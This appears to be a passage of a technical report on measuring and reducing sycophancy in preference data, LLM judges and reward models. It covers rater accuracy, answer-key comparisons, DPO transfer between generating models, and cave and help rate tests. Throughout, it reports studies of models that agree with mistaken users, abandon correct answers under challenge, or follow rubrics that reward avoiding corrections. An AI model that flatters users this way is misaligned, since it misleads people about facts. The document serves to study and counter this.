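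Few studies measure expert accuracy directly, partly because researchers so often treat expert labels as the correct answers. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave language models 1,000 labelling questions from finance, law and biomedicine. Four models without extended reasoning matched the experts' agreed labels 64% to 69% of the time on average. Current models may well do better. The study counted every disagreement as a model error, so it could not have detected expert errors.

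Experts can agree closely without being accurate. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts reached a kappa of 0.85 (where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but only after reconciling their differences. Crowd workers reached 0.07. This low score suggests that the crowd workers were often wrong, since people who are usually right will usually agree, but kappa can also be low when nearly every item has the same correct label.

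### Search, code execution and practice

A developer can also keep the same raters and help them check accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked 475 people, who could search the web, to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers compared the participants' judgements of 1,918 sentences with labels from more careful human raters.

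Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. The participants evidently tended to get the same sentences wrong, even though all of them could search.

An AI fact-checker with its own search tool was 87.7% accurate. It answered each question 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using people for those sentences and the fact-checker for the others raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

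The researchers then tested ways of helping people with the 280 hard sentences. Showing them the AI's search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict gave no significant improvement, because people followed the verdict whether it was right or wrong. With evidence alone, they did better when the AI's unseen verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. When people labelled the hard sentences with this help, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

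This matters for sycophancy because raters may defer to an AI verdict on their screen, just as they may defer to the user's opinion. A developer who adds the verdict to fill gaps in raters' knowledge may lead them to defer to the assistant instead of the user.

Practice improved accuracy about as much as any tool did. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%, though some of the weaker participants may have left. The evidence display no longer made a measurable difference, and the full display, with verdict and confidence, now made people less accurate.

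For language models, the benefit of tools depends on the task. Findeis and colleagues gave LLM judges web search and code execution and tested them on pairs with a known answer:

| Task | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual responses | GPT-4o, short prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual responses | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition-level code | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
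| Competition-level code | Judge with the detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |

On the factual pairs, a better prompt produced most of the improvement that search did. On code, every judge without tools did worse than chance because it tended to prefer incorrect code written by GPT-4 to a correct reference solution. Running the code largely removed that preference. On hard maths problems, the tools helped some judges, but the best judge used none. On easy coding problems, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

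In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a voting site where users run two programs before choosing one. Most LLM judges matched the users' votes better when the researchers showed the judges the results of running the code. This suggests that execution matters to people's choices, but it measures agreement with votes, not correctness. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that near-ties made up 41% of the BigCodeArena data, compared with 17.6% in Chatbot Arena. Even after running both programs, users also cared about qualities that tests don't measure, such as design and readability.

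Some developers now require raters to check responses. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told raters to use a search engine for factual claims and to have a language model run any code whose correctness was in question. Raters could consult other models but had to make the decision themselves. LLM judges then labelled many more comparisons, guided by similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. The largest resulting reward model, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed every other open reward model on seven benchmarks. Ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the method, supported using both the human labels and the checking rules.

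Those rules help raters who can't tell which answer is right, but they do nothing about raters who knowingly choose the kinder one.

More time may also help, but none of these experiments varied time alone. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue could explain why their human raters did worse than the best tool-using judges. A developer could test this cheaply by giving a random half of the raters twice as long per comparison at the same hourly pay.

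### What expertise leaves in place

Replacing crowd workers with experts reduces ignorance. Its effect on self-agreement is less obvious.

The hypothetical raters in the previous section gave a response 0.5 points for being correct, 0.3 for agreeing with the user and 0.8 for matching their own belief. When the user was wrong, raters who shared the mistake chose the correct response 35% of the time, and raters who knew the answer chose it 73% of the time. Teaching the mistaken raters the answer would therefore remove most of their false agreement with the user. They would still favour responses that matched their own beliefs, but those beliefs would now be true. They would also still favour agreement with the user, and without that preference they would choose the correct response 79% of the time.

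Experts may favour their own beliefs more strongly, since they have better reason to trust them. If a belief carried 1.6 points instead of 0.8, raters who knew the answer would choose the correct response 86% of the time, but raters who shared the user's mistake would choose it only 20% of the time. Such experts would label settled questions well, but where their field is wrong they would do worse than crowd workers with the same mistaken belief. For example, an expert who learned a rule that later research overturned would confidently reward a user for repeating it.

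Jha's data can't show whether real experts behave this way, because they don't include what the raters believed. Adding experts to the experiment in the previous section could test this, by comparing experts and crowd workers who held the same belief beforehand. If experts with a misconception reward it as often as crowd workers with the same misconception, expertise helps only by making misconceptions rarer.

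### When the rater also wrote the prompt

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models and policies become more sycophantic when the raters wrote the prompts themselves. This assumes that raters favour responses that agree with their own views. If they favour agreement mainly because it seems kind, having other people label the responses should matter less.

The size of the effect would depend on how common the mistake is. Suppose 90% of the people who write a certain false claim believe it, but only 30% of independent raters do. At the rates assumed for the hypothetical raters above, the claim's authors would choose the agreeing response 61% of the time and independent raters 38%. If the claim were a popular misconception that 80% of independent raters also believed, they would choose the agreeing response 57% of the time, so hiring them would make almost no difference.

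Shapira and colleagues do not test the conjecture, and the evidence from existing datasets is indirect. The audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a clearer preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, where raters judge answers to their own messages, than in Community Alignment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment. For more than 2,500 prompts in that dataset, at least ten people judged the same responses, so most of those raters can't have written the prompt.

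That pattern fits the conjecture, but Zhang and colleagues also made the responses differ in values, which changes the choice raters face. On invalid moral claims, raters rewarded agreement far more in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, although raters in both datasets wrote their own prompts. One reason may be that HH-RLHF's role-playing crowdworkers did not always believe what they typed. If the conjecture is right, the effect probably depends on whether raters hold the belief rather than on whether they wrote the message.

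A direct test would use real messages that contain a factual error. Each message's author and several other people would label the same mixed pairs. The other people would first answer the underlying question, which would show who shares the author's mistake. If authors chose false agreement more often than the others did overall, the conjecture would be right about the labels. Comparing authors with only the people who share their mistake would show whether authors also enjoy being told they are right. Researchers would then train one reward model on the authors' labels and another on the other people's labels, and compare the reward tilt. If authors chose false agreement 50% of the time and independent raters 40%, about 390 independent labels from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

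Filtering out careless users does not replace such a test. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a company can't plant test questions among its users' own prompts. They propose generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then estimating each user's attentiveness from their votes. If the stronger model's response is better 70% of the time, an attentive user should pick it about 70% of the time, while a user who clicks at random should pick it about half the time.

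The method measures attention, so it can't distinguish users who reward correctness from users who reward agreement. Suppose a user always votes for the more agreeable response. If the stronger model is more agreeable in 70% of pairs, this user votes for it 70% of the time and looks attentive, so their votes stay in the data. If the stronger model corrects people more often, the same user looks careless and the filter removes them. Filtering can therefore increase or reduce false agreement, depending on which two models the company pairs.

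### Language models as judges

An LLM judge did not write the prompt and has no feelings to protect, but it learned its preferences from people. Jha tested three open models on samples of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. The agreement figures below cover only the comparisons where the judge chose the same response both times.

| Judge | Agrees with experts | Agrees with crowd | Reverses its choice when the order changes |
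|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A claim such as "our judge agrees with people 54% of the time" therefore depends on which people the developer hired. There was no answer key, so this gap doesn't show that the judges were less accurate. Jha suggests that the judges' own training data may have come mostly from crowd workers, but could not check this.

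The order of the responses and the format of the answer both mattered far more than the choice between experts and crowd workers. When Jha asked one judge for a bare number instead of a short structured record, it gave the same label only 47.2% of the time. A developer should at least show every pair in both orders and discard or flag those where the preference reverses.

Judges also follow written criteria, called rubrics, which can reward agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, chosen from a list of 3,602 because a judge told to apply them seemed likely to favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one emphasising its opposite. The request for criteria did not mention sycophancy.

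The researchers then trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, for each of the 40 rubrics. For each of about 31,000 prompts, the model wrote several responses, a judge scored them by the rubric, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. After 1,000 training steps, another grader counted how often each trained model agreed with users when it should have objected.

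Models trained to emphasise the values did so 39.88% of the time, and models trained on the opposite rubrics did so 36.93% of the time, a gap of 2.95 points. A judge with a neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so about two thirds of the gap came from emphasising the values and one third from suppressing them. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and was still growing when training stopped.

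These figures don't show how much sycophancy rubrics cause in commercial models, because the researchers picked the values most likely to show an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values produced gaps in both directions. The wording of the rubrics is more instructive. Under the one for social harmony, the judge had to favour responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A person reading that line would probably have removed it, so the easiest safeguard is to have someone read every rubric before training starts.

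Explicitly instructing a judge against sycophancy may not stop it from preferring sycophantic responses. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a judge's written principles discouraged sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to the judge's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Matching the rater to the task

The first three rows below follow fairly directly from the accuracy studies. The others depend more on judgement because their questions have no answer key.

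| Task | Who should label | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Code or maths with a test or reference answer | The test, with people judging readability and design | Make sure the test covers what the user asked for |
| Facts that a search can settle | A model with search where it is confident, and practised people with search for the rest | Show people the evidence but not the model's verdict |
| Medicine, law and other specialist questions | At least two experts | Record each expert's own answer before they see the responses |
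| Whether a response met the user's need | The user | Don't treat the vote as evidence that a claim is true |
| Quarrels and personal decisions | People who are not involved | Have them judge the same quarrel as told by the other side |
| Contested moral or political questions | A broad sample of people | Keep each person's label, not just the majority's |

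## Building comparisons whose right answer is known

If a question has a reference answer or a test, a developer can label a comparison without asking anyone which response they prefer. The developer can also decide what the user in the prompt believes, and so can build preference data in which agreement with the user does not predict the label.

### Crossing the answer with the user's view

These comparisons use the same materials as the rater experiment described earlier: questions with a settled answer, a correct and an incorrect response to each, and a user who is right, is wrong or gives no view. But here every question appears with all three kinds of user, and the label comes from the answer key instead of a rater, so the correct response is always preferred.

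A hundred questions produce 300 comparisons. In 100 of them, the user has no view for either response to agree with. The preferred response agrees with the user in the 100 where the user is right and disagrees in the 100 where the user is wrong. Someone who knew only which response agreed with the user would predict 100 of those 200 labels correctly, no better than chance.

The result depends on having equal numbers of right and wrong users:

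| Users in the data | Labels predicted by choosing agreement | Labels predicted by choosing disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100 right, 100 wrong | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| 80 right, 20 wrong | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| 100 wrong | 0 of 100 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |

Every label in all three datasets is correct, so correct labels alone don't prevent the problem. If a dataset contains only mistaken users, a reward model can fit it perfectly by rewarding contradiction, without using any information about which answers are correct. Developers may be drawn to such a dataset because those are the cases they want to fix.

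Rewarding agreement with the user does the most harm on questions the reward model can't answer. If agreement is the only available signal, Bradley-Terry training sets the reward gap between the agreeing and disagreeing responses to the log-odds that the user is right. The gap is 1.39 points when 80% of users are right and zero when half are. When every user is wrong, no finite gap is optimal, so further training keeps lowering the reward for agreement.

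Pairing every question with both stances balances the data exactly across every topic and level of difficulty. Assigning each question one stance at random would require half as many prompts but balance the data only roughly. With 100 questions, anywhere from 40 to 60 users might be right, and users might be right on most of the hard questions even if they were right on exactly half overall.

Balancing the comparisons so that the user's opinion doesn't predict the right answer removes a useful clue. Most real users are right, so when the reward model can't answer a question, siding with the user is more accurate than guessing at random. But an assistant trained to do this would repeat users' opinions back to them on exactly the questions it was least able to answer. Users would become more confident without learning anything, so the clue is usually worth giving up.

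The design also works for responses that address the user directly. A response that opens with "You're right" gives the correct answer when the user is right and the incorrect one when the user is wrong, so it is the correct choice in half of the comparisons. Differences in length or formatting still have to be handled separately.

### Existing prompts that state a view

SycophancyEval, a set of tests published by Sharma and colleagues, contains prompts close to this design. Questions from TruthfulQA and TriviaQA appear alone and with a remark in which the user hesitantly suggests the right answer, rejects it or suggests a wrong one. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most robust of the five models tested, all from 2023 or earlier.

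The set has no paired responses, so a developer would have to add them. The user is wrong in two of the three kinds of prompt, so if all three were used equally, favoring the response that disagrees with the user would match two thirds of the labels. Adding a fourth kind of user, who rejects a wrong answer, would restore the balance. It would also separate agreeing with the user from repeating whatever answer the prompt mentions, because users would then believe the answer they name in half the prompts and reject it in the other half.

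An older dataset made the user's view independent of the truth to train models rather than test them. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned examples from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented professor agreed or disagreed with each claim at random, and the target answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers trained four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM directly on the target answers, without comparisons or a reward model.

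The researchers first filtered a pool of 100,000 examples, removing the claims that each model judged wrongly when no user gave an opinion. If a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, the target answers seem to side with the user at random, and the model may learn to answer at random too. One 62-billion-parameter model rejected nearly all false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when a user endorsed them, but only with this filter. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum, with or without the filter.

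All the sums in that test were false, so a model that had learned to contradict users would also have scored perfectly. Wei and colleagues did not test true sums, because in early trials the models couldn't reliably recognise them even when no user opinion was given. The better evidence comes from questions of opinion, which the training data didn't include. On those questions, the trained models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often.

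SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, covers morals, the user's character, the user's own work and the nature of AI, as well as facts and trivia. The messages span 210 combinations of subject, persuasive tactic, stakes and openness to correction, with about 16 in each. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

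SycoDrift labels each claim as invalid, contested, unverifiable but grounded, or unverifiable and distorted. No claim is labeled "valid", so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model still agrees with people who have their facts right. A developer who trained on it would need to add examples of such people.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Several public benchmarks for reward models and LLM judges supply pairs with a known correct response but don't control the user's view. Adding the three stances to each pair would turn these benchmarks into crossed data.

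The difficult part is finding a wrong response that isn't obviously wrong. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o each hard question several times and kept the questions it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge can't find the right one by recognising the better model's style.

Frick, Li and colleagues did the same with four models and 32 responses per prompt in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, keeps questions with known answers separate from its 16,038 human votes from Chatbot Arena, so a developer can see whether a reward model is better at predicting votes or at finding correct answers. A baseline that scored responses only on verbosity chose the correct one 46% of the time overall and 31% on code.

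*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) inserted errors into correct chat answers. One correct answer links Schrödinger's cat to quantum superposition, and the wrong version replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, then gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

RM-Bench varies style independently of correctness, much as the design above varies the user's view. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect response, both written in concise, detailed and formatted versions, which gives nine pairs to compare. When the incorrect response had the more elaborate style, leading reward models in 2024 chose the correct one only 46.6% of the time.

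The source of the labels can also vary within a benchmark. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used code to check whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", and inspected every maths item by hand. For factual questions, they required two language models to agree on the label, with spot checks, but the models can agree on a wrong label if they make the same error.

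*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution about labels from LLM judges. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The study also reports recent scores for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on samples from three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of labels | Result in the original paper | Kimi K3, September 2026 |
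|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | About 1,300 prompts, each in three styles | Unit tests, answer keys and human checks | About 70% for leading reward models | 83.6% of 286 pairs |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts, most with one correct response in four | Code, people and language models, depending on the subject | 84.1% for the best model | 94.4% of 414 pairs |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Answer keys and code tests | GPT-4o slightly above chance | 93.5% of 154 pairs |
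| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses | Answer keys and automatic tests | 69% for the best model | Not reported |

JudgeBench is now largely solved, but the gain on RewardBench 2 may be smaller than it looks. The original test usually requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones, while Kimi K3 compared the correct response with only one wrong response at a time. If errors were independent across pairs, a 94.4% success rate on pairs would correspond to about 84% on the original task.

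Cao and colleagues also show that style can reveal the known answer. They had 21 judges compare responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and detail, and learned from the labels how much weight to give each attribute. Several judges then reached nearly perfect accuracy on the study's RM-Bench pairs, a result the researchers link to clear style differences between the two responses.

Before training on such data, a developer can try to predict the labels using only each response's length, formatting, tone and agreement with the user. If the predictions are accurate on new questions, a reward model can also learn to score responses by those features instead of correctness.

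### What the generating models pass on

Comparisons also contain information about which model wrote which response. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this information can make a model more sycophantic even if the data contains almost no sycophancy (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

They studied OLMo 3, an open model whose developers release its training data and intermediate versions. Its preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In about half the comparisons, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the small model Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

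To measure sycophancy, the researchers took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced a rate of 35% or 38% (the paper gives both figures). Swapping the labels on those pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%.

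Swapping the labels doesn't solve the problem, because it teaches the model to imitate the weaker model. Accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%, although about a fifth of the answers didn't include a choice, mostly because they exceeded the length limit.

When one model writes every preferred response and another writes every rejected one, the label simply records the author. The Bradley-Terry score that best predicts the labels is

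$$r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model would write response $y$. Anything more typical of the preferred model raises the score, whether or not the developer wanted it.

Qwen3-32B abandoned correct answers 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about 22. If the score carried over to these challenges, giving in would earn about 3.1 points. After training, OLMo gave in more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B, as expected if training exaggerates the difference between the two models instead of copying either. Across 15 pairs of generating models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's sycophancy.

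An audit of the labels would have missed the problem. An LLM judge found agreement with the user in about 6% of both preferred and rejected responses. When only one response endorsed a user's premise, it won 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% if it was false. Solving for the two weights from earlier sections gives

$$a+c=1.93,\qquad a-c=-2.13,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=-0.10,\quad c=2.03$$

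By this measure, the data strongly rewards correctness and slightly penalises agreement, yet training on it more than doubled the model's sycophancy.

Filtering did not help either. Blank and colleagues used the model's internal activations to find the comparisons most closely associated with the change in behaviour. Removing 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons had little effect. A random sample of 75,000 Qwen pairs produced about as much sycophancy as the full dataset, while a sample of 10,000 raised the rate only from 12% to 14%. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

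Changing who writes the responses worked better. Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on preference data in which a judge chose between responses from many models. Its rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When the researchers kept the prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, the rate rose to 27%. This may help explain why *Don't Blame The Preferences*, described in the first section, found that preference training raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others.

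The effect also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong option, OLMo gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so DPO had almost no room to raise the rate. The trained models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers measured sycophancy only on multiple-choice questions.

Blank and colleagues recommend drawing preferred and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic. In practice, this could mean letting a judge choose from a large pool, although the judged half of OLMo's data still raised the rate of sycophancy from 12% to 21%. For questions with known answers, it is simpler to have one model write both responses, as in JudgeBench, so that the label can't be guessed from which model wrote the response. Blank and colleagues did not test this. They also did not train separate reward models, but the formula for the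 best-fitting score applies to those as well.

### Advice, templates and faulty keys

Few quarrels or personal plans have a single right answer, but some involve a fact that can be checked. If a user asks for help designing a storm shelter under an oak, a response that ignores the danger of sheltering under a tree is wrong, even though the user didn't ask a factual question. Developers can build pairs of responses around such facts and label them with confidence.

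To check whether training on facts carries over to moral and personal messages, a developer can keep such messages, like those in SycoDrift, out of the training data and measure inappropriate agreement on them before and after training. The test should also include users who deserve support.

User opinions written from a template are easy to recognise, so a model may learn to resist only opinions worded that way. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, every user was a professor with a PhD in linguistics who agreed or disagreed in the same words. Sycophancy decreased more on the two tests whose prompts resembled that template than on the two whose prompts didn't.

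Testing on held-out questions doesn't detect this problem if they use the old wording. A developer should hold out whole templates and also test on opinions taken from real messages. A developer can also train a small classifier to distinguish the artificial prompts from real ones. If it almost always succeeds, a reward model could learn one rule for artificial prompts and another for real users.

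More natural wording makes the data harder to control. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two LLM judges identify the persuasive tactic in 210 SycoDrift messages without seeing the intended one. The judges detected the intended tactic in 75.7% of messages, but both labeled it the main tactic in only 23.3%. Generated stances need a similar blind check that the user's view is clear, because an unclear view could put a comparison in the wrong group.

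Answer keys also contain errors, but crossed data limits their effect. If 5 of the 100 keys are wrong, 15 of the 300 labels favour a false answer. In one version of the question, a faulty key rewards agreeing with a user who is wrong, and in another it rewards contradicting a user who is right, so agreement still predicts exactly half the labels. If the dataset contained only users whom the key marks as wrong, all five errors would reward contradicting users who were right.

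Even when the answer key is right, the program that applies it can mislabel responses. Tan and colleagues found that automatic checkers had rejected some correct answers because of minor formatting differences, which meant a judge could pick the response labeled correct by its format. They used a second language model to check each answer and removed the cases where its verdict differed from the checker's.

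Removing every disputed item is risky when the subject is misconceptions, because the disputed items may be the ones that models get wrong. It is safer to have several strong models answer the questions without seeing the answer key, then have a person review any question where the models agree with each other but not with the key. Kimi K3 missed about 10 of its 154 JudgeBench pairs, so reviewing its mistakes would take little time.

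Another weakness of public answer keys is that a model may have seen them in training. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite warnings from surveys that this can make a model look better at new problems than it is. A simple test is to change the numbers in maths questions and work out the new answers. If accuracy drops sharply on the altered questions, the model probably remembered the original answers.

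## Testing a reward model for a taste for agreement

Developers can use questions with an answer key to test a reward model as well as to train one. The test needs no raters, and a developer can change one sentence in a prompt and measure the effect on the scores.

The two procedures below test whether a reward model favors responses that agree with the user. One changes the user's opinion and scores the same responses again. The other leaves the prompt unchanged and compares many responses that agree with the user to many that correct the user.

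### Changing the user's opinion

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested reward models on multiple-choice questions by adding a sentence in which the user suggests an answer. A developer can run the test in four steps:

1. Write one short response for each option, such as "The answer is 42."
2. Score every response to the bare question and note which scores highest.
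3. If the right answer scores highest, add a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is 36", and score the same responses again.
4. If a wrong answer scores highest, add a sentence in which the user suggests the right one, and score again.

The cave rate is the share of questions in step 3 on which the reward model switches to the user's wrong answer. The help rate is the share of questions in step 4 on which the user's suggestion leads the reward model to rank the right answer highest.

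Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family described earlier. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the team behind RewardBench 2, and DeBERTa, a much smaller model from 2023. The questions cover school maths (GSM8K-MC), 57 academic subjects (MMLU), facts with believable wrong answers (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench). Each cell gives the cave rate, then the help rate, in per cent.

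| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9 / 61.1 | 55.3 / 27.8 | 58.4 / 43.9 | 68.7 / 41.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6 / 69.1 | 34.6 / 35.5 | 33.6 / 18.6 | 54.5 / 65.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2 / 35.3 | 21.9 / 45.2 | 19.5 / 36.9 | 36.5 / 57.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6 / 96.3 | 50.0 / 82.6 | 26.5 / 70.1 | 55.4 / 78.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0 / 50.2 | 23.9 / 43.4 | 11.7 / 27.3 | 30.5 / 35.9 |

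Every reward model scored incorrect answers that agreed with the user above correct ones on at least a tenth of the questions in every set. Four of the five did so most often on maths, perhaps because a bare answer contains no working that could expose an error.

Accuracy on a general benchmark predicts these rates poorly. Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest RewardBench 2 score of the five models, 89.4%, but it caved twice as often on maths as Skywork-Qwen-8B, which scored 85.4%. AllenAI-Llama-8B scored ten points higher on that benchmark than the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, but caved more often on three of the four question sets.

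### Why the cave rate needs the help rate

A reward model that ignored everything users said, or always contradicted them, would have a cave rate and a help rate of zero. One that always agreed with the user would score 100% on both, and AllenAI-Llama-8B comes close to that on maths.

Which reward model is more accurate can depend on how often users are right. Suppose AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B both put the right answer on top for 70% of MMLU questions when the user suggests nothing. Suppose also that a right suggestion never does damage and a wrong one never helps. The rates in the table then give these accuracies:

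| | User is right | User is wrong | 80% of users right | 50% of users right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 35% | 83% | 65% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84% | 55% | 78% | 69% |

Of two reward models, the one that favors agreement with the user more strongly is more accurate overall when most users are right. A developer who compared them on typical traffic by overall accuracy alone would choose that model, even though it is worse at judging responses to mistaken users.

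A crude bonus for agreement can push a reward model's help rate above its cave rate, a pattern that looks like discernment. Suppose a reward model adds one point to whatever answer the user suggests. A wrong suggestion makes it cave wherever the right answer led by less than a point, and a right suggestion helps wherever the right answer trailed by less than a point. If 20% of the leads and 45% of the deficits are that small, the cave rate is 20% and the help rate is 45%, almost exactly the rates of Skywork-Qwen-8B on MMLU. This is a realistic possibility because reward models often have smaller margins on questions they get wrong.

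The reward model's scores contain more information than the count of switches. For each question, a developer can suggest the right answer in one prompt and a wrong answer in another, then record how much each suggestion raises the score of the answer it names. Equal increases indicate a plain bonus for agreement. If the increase is much larger for right answers, the reward model is distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent.

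### Lucky guesses and unstable scores

With four options, a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones will rank the right answer first about a quarter of the time by chance. The test counts these chance successes as knowledge, and any change to the prompt is likely to make the model rank a different answer first.

One way to check whether a reward model is unstable is to have the user suggest the right answer on questions it already gets right. If the model then drops the right answer, it cannot be doing so to agree with the user. Across the four question sets, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the user's answer in 99.6% of these cases and Skywork-Qwen-8B in 95.9%, but DeBERTa did so in only 60.2%. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions DeBERTa had got right, it favored the user's answer 63.3% of the time, so its original ranking made almost no difference. Many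 of DeBERTa's switches to wrong answers suggested by the user therefore probably reflect instability rather than a taste for agreement.

A developer can use two simple controls. One is to add a sentence that suggests no answer, such as "This one came up at work", and count how many rankings change anyway. The other is to score each bare question in several wordings and keep only the questions for which the reward model's ranking stays the same.

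Two reward models' cave rates should be compared on questions that both models get right. Otherwise, the rates may come from different questions. A weak model may get only the easy questions right, while a strong one also gets hard questions right by narrow margins, so the strong model faces a harder test.

### When the user's suggestion is evidence

Switching to the user's answer can be reasonable. Suppose users choose the right one of four options 70% of the time and otherwise choose a wrong one at random. A judge is 60% sure of option A and splits the rest of its confidence evenly among the other three. If a user then suggests B, B becomes 52% likely and A 33%, so the judge should switch. This judge should follow the user whenever its confidence in its own answer is below 70%.

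Fein and colleagues partly deal with this by calculating the cave rate only on questions that the reward model gets right without help. But a right answer can score only slightly higher than a wrong one, and then deferring to the user may still be sensible. Checking whether the switches occur mainly on close questions doesn't distinguish sensible deference from a taste for agreement, because a fixed bonus for agreement would also reverse the smallest leads first.

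A better control makes the suggestion worthless as evidence. The user can say, "I rolled a die and it picked 36, so I'm going with 36." If the score for 36 rises as much as it did under the ordinary suggestion, the reward model is not responding to evidence. Attributing the ordinary suggestion to a stranger, as BASIL does, also works here.

### Measuring the reward tilt

Bare answers can't show how a reward model scores the explanations in real responses. Shapira and colleagues used full responses to measure the reward tilt, the average amount by which agreeing responses outscore correcting ones when the user is wrong.

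The researchers took questions from SycophancyEval and had a language model write 128 responses to each prompt. For 64 of them, they told the model to support the user's stance and never correct it. For the other 64, they told it to put factual accuracy first and say so if the user was wrong. Three open reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all the responses.

The calculation below uses invented scores, with four responses of each kind instead of 64. The question about muscle is one of the researchers' own examples.

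| User's false belief | Agreeing responses | Correcting responses | Reward tilt | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle turns into fat without exercise | 1.9, 1.7, 1.5, 1.3 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.60 − 1.10 = +0.50 | Agreeing |
| Lightning never strikes the same oak twice | 2.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.80 − 1.15 = −0.35 | Agreeing |
| The Great Wall is visible from space | 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 2.2, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 0.00 − 1.90 = −1.90 | Correcting |

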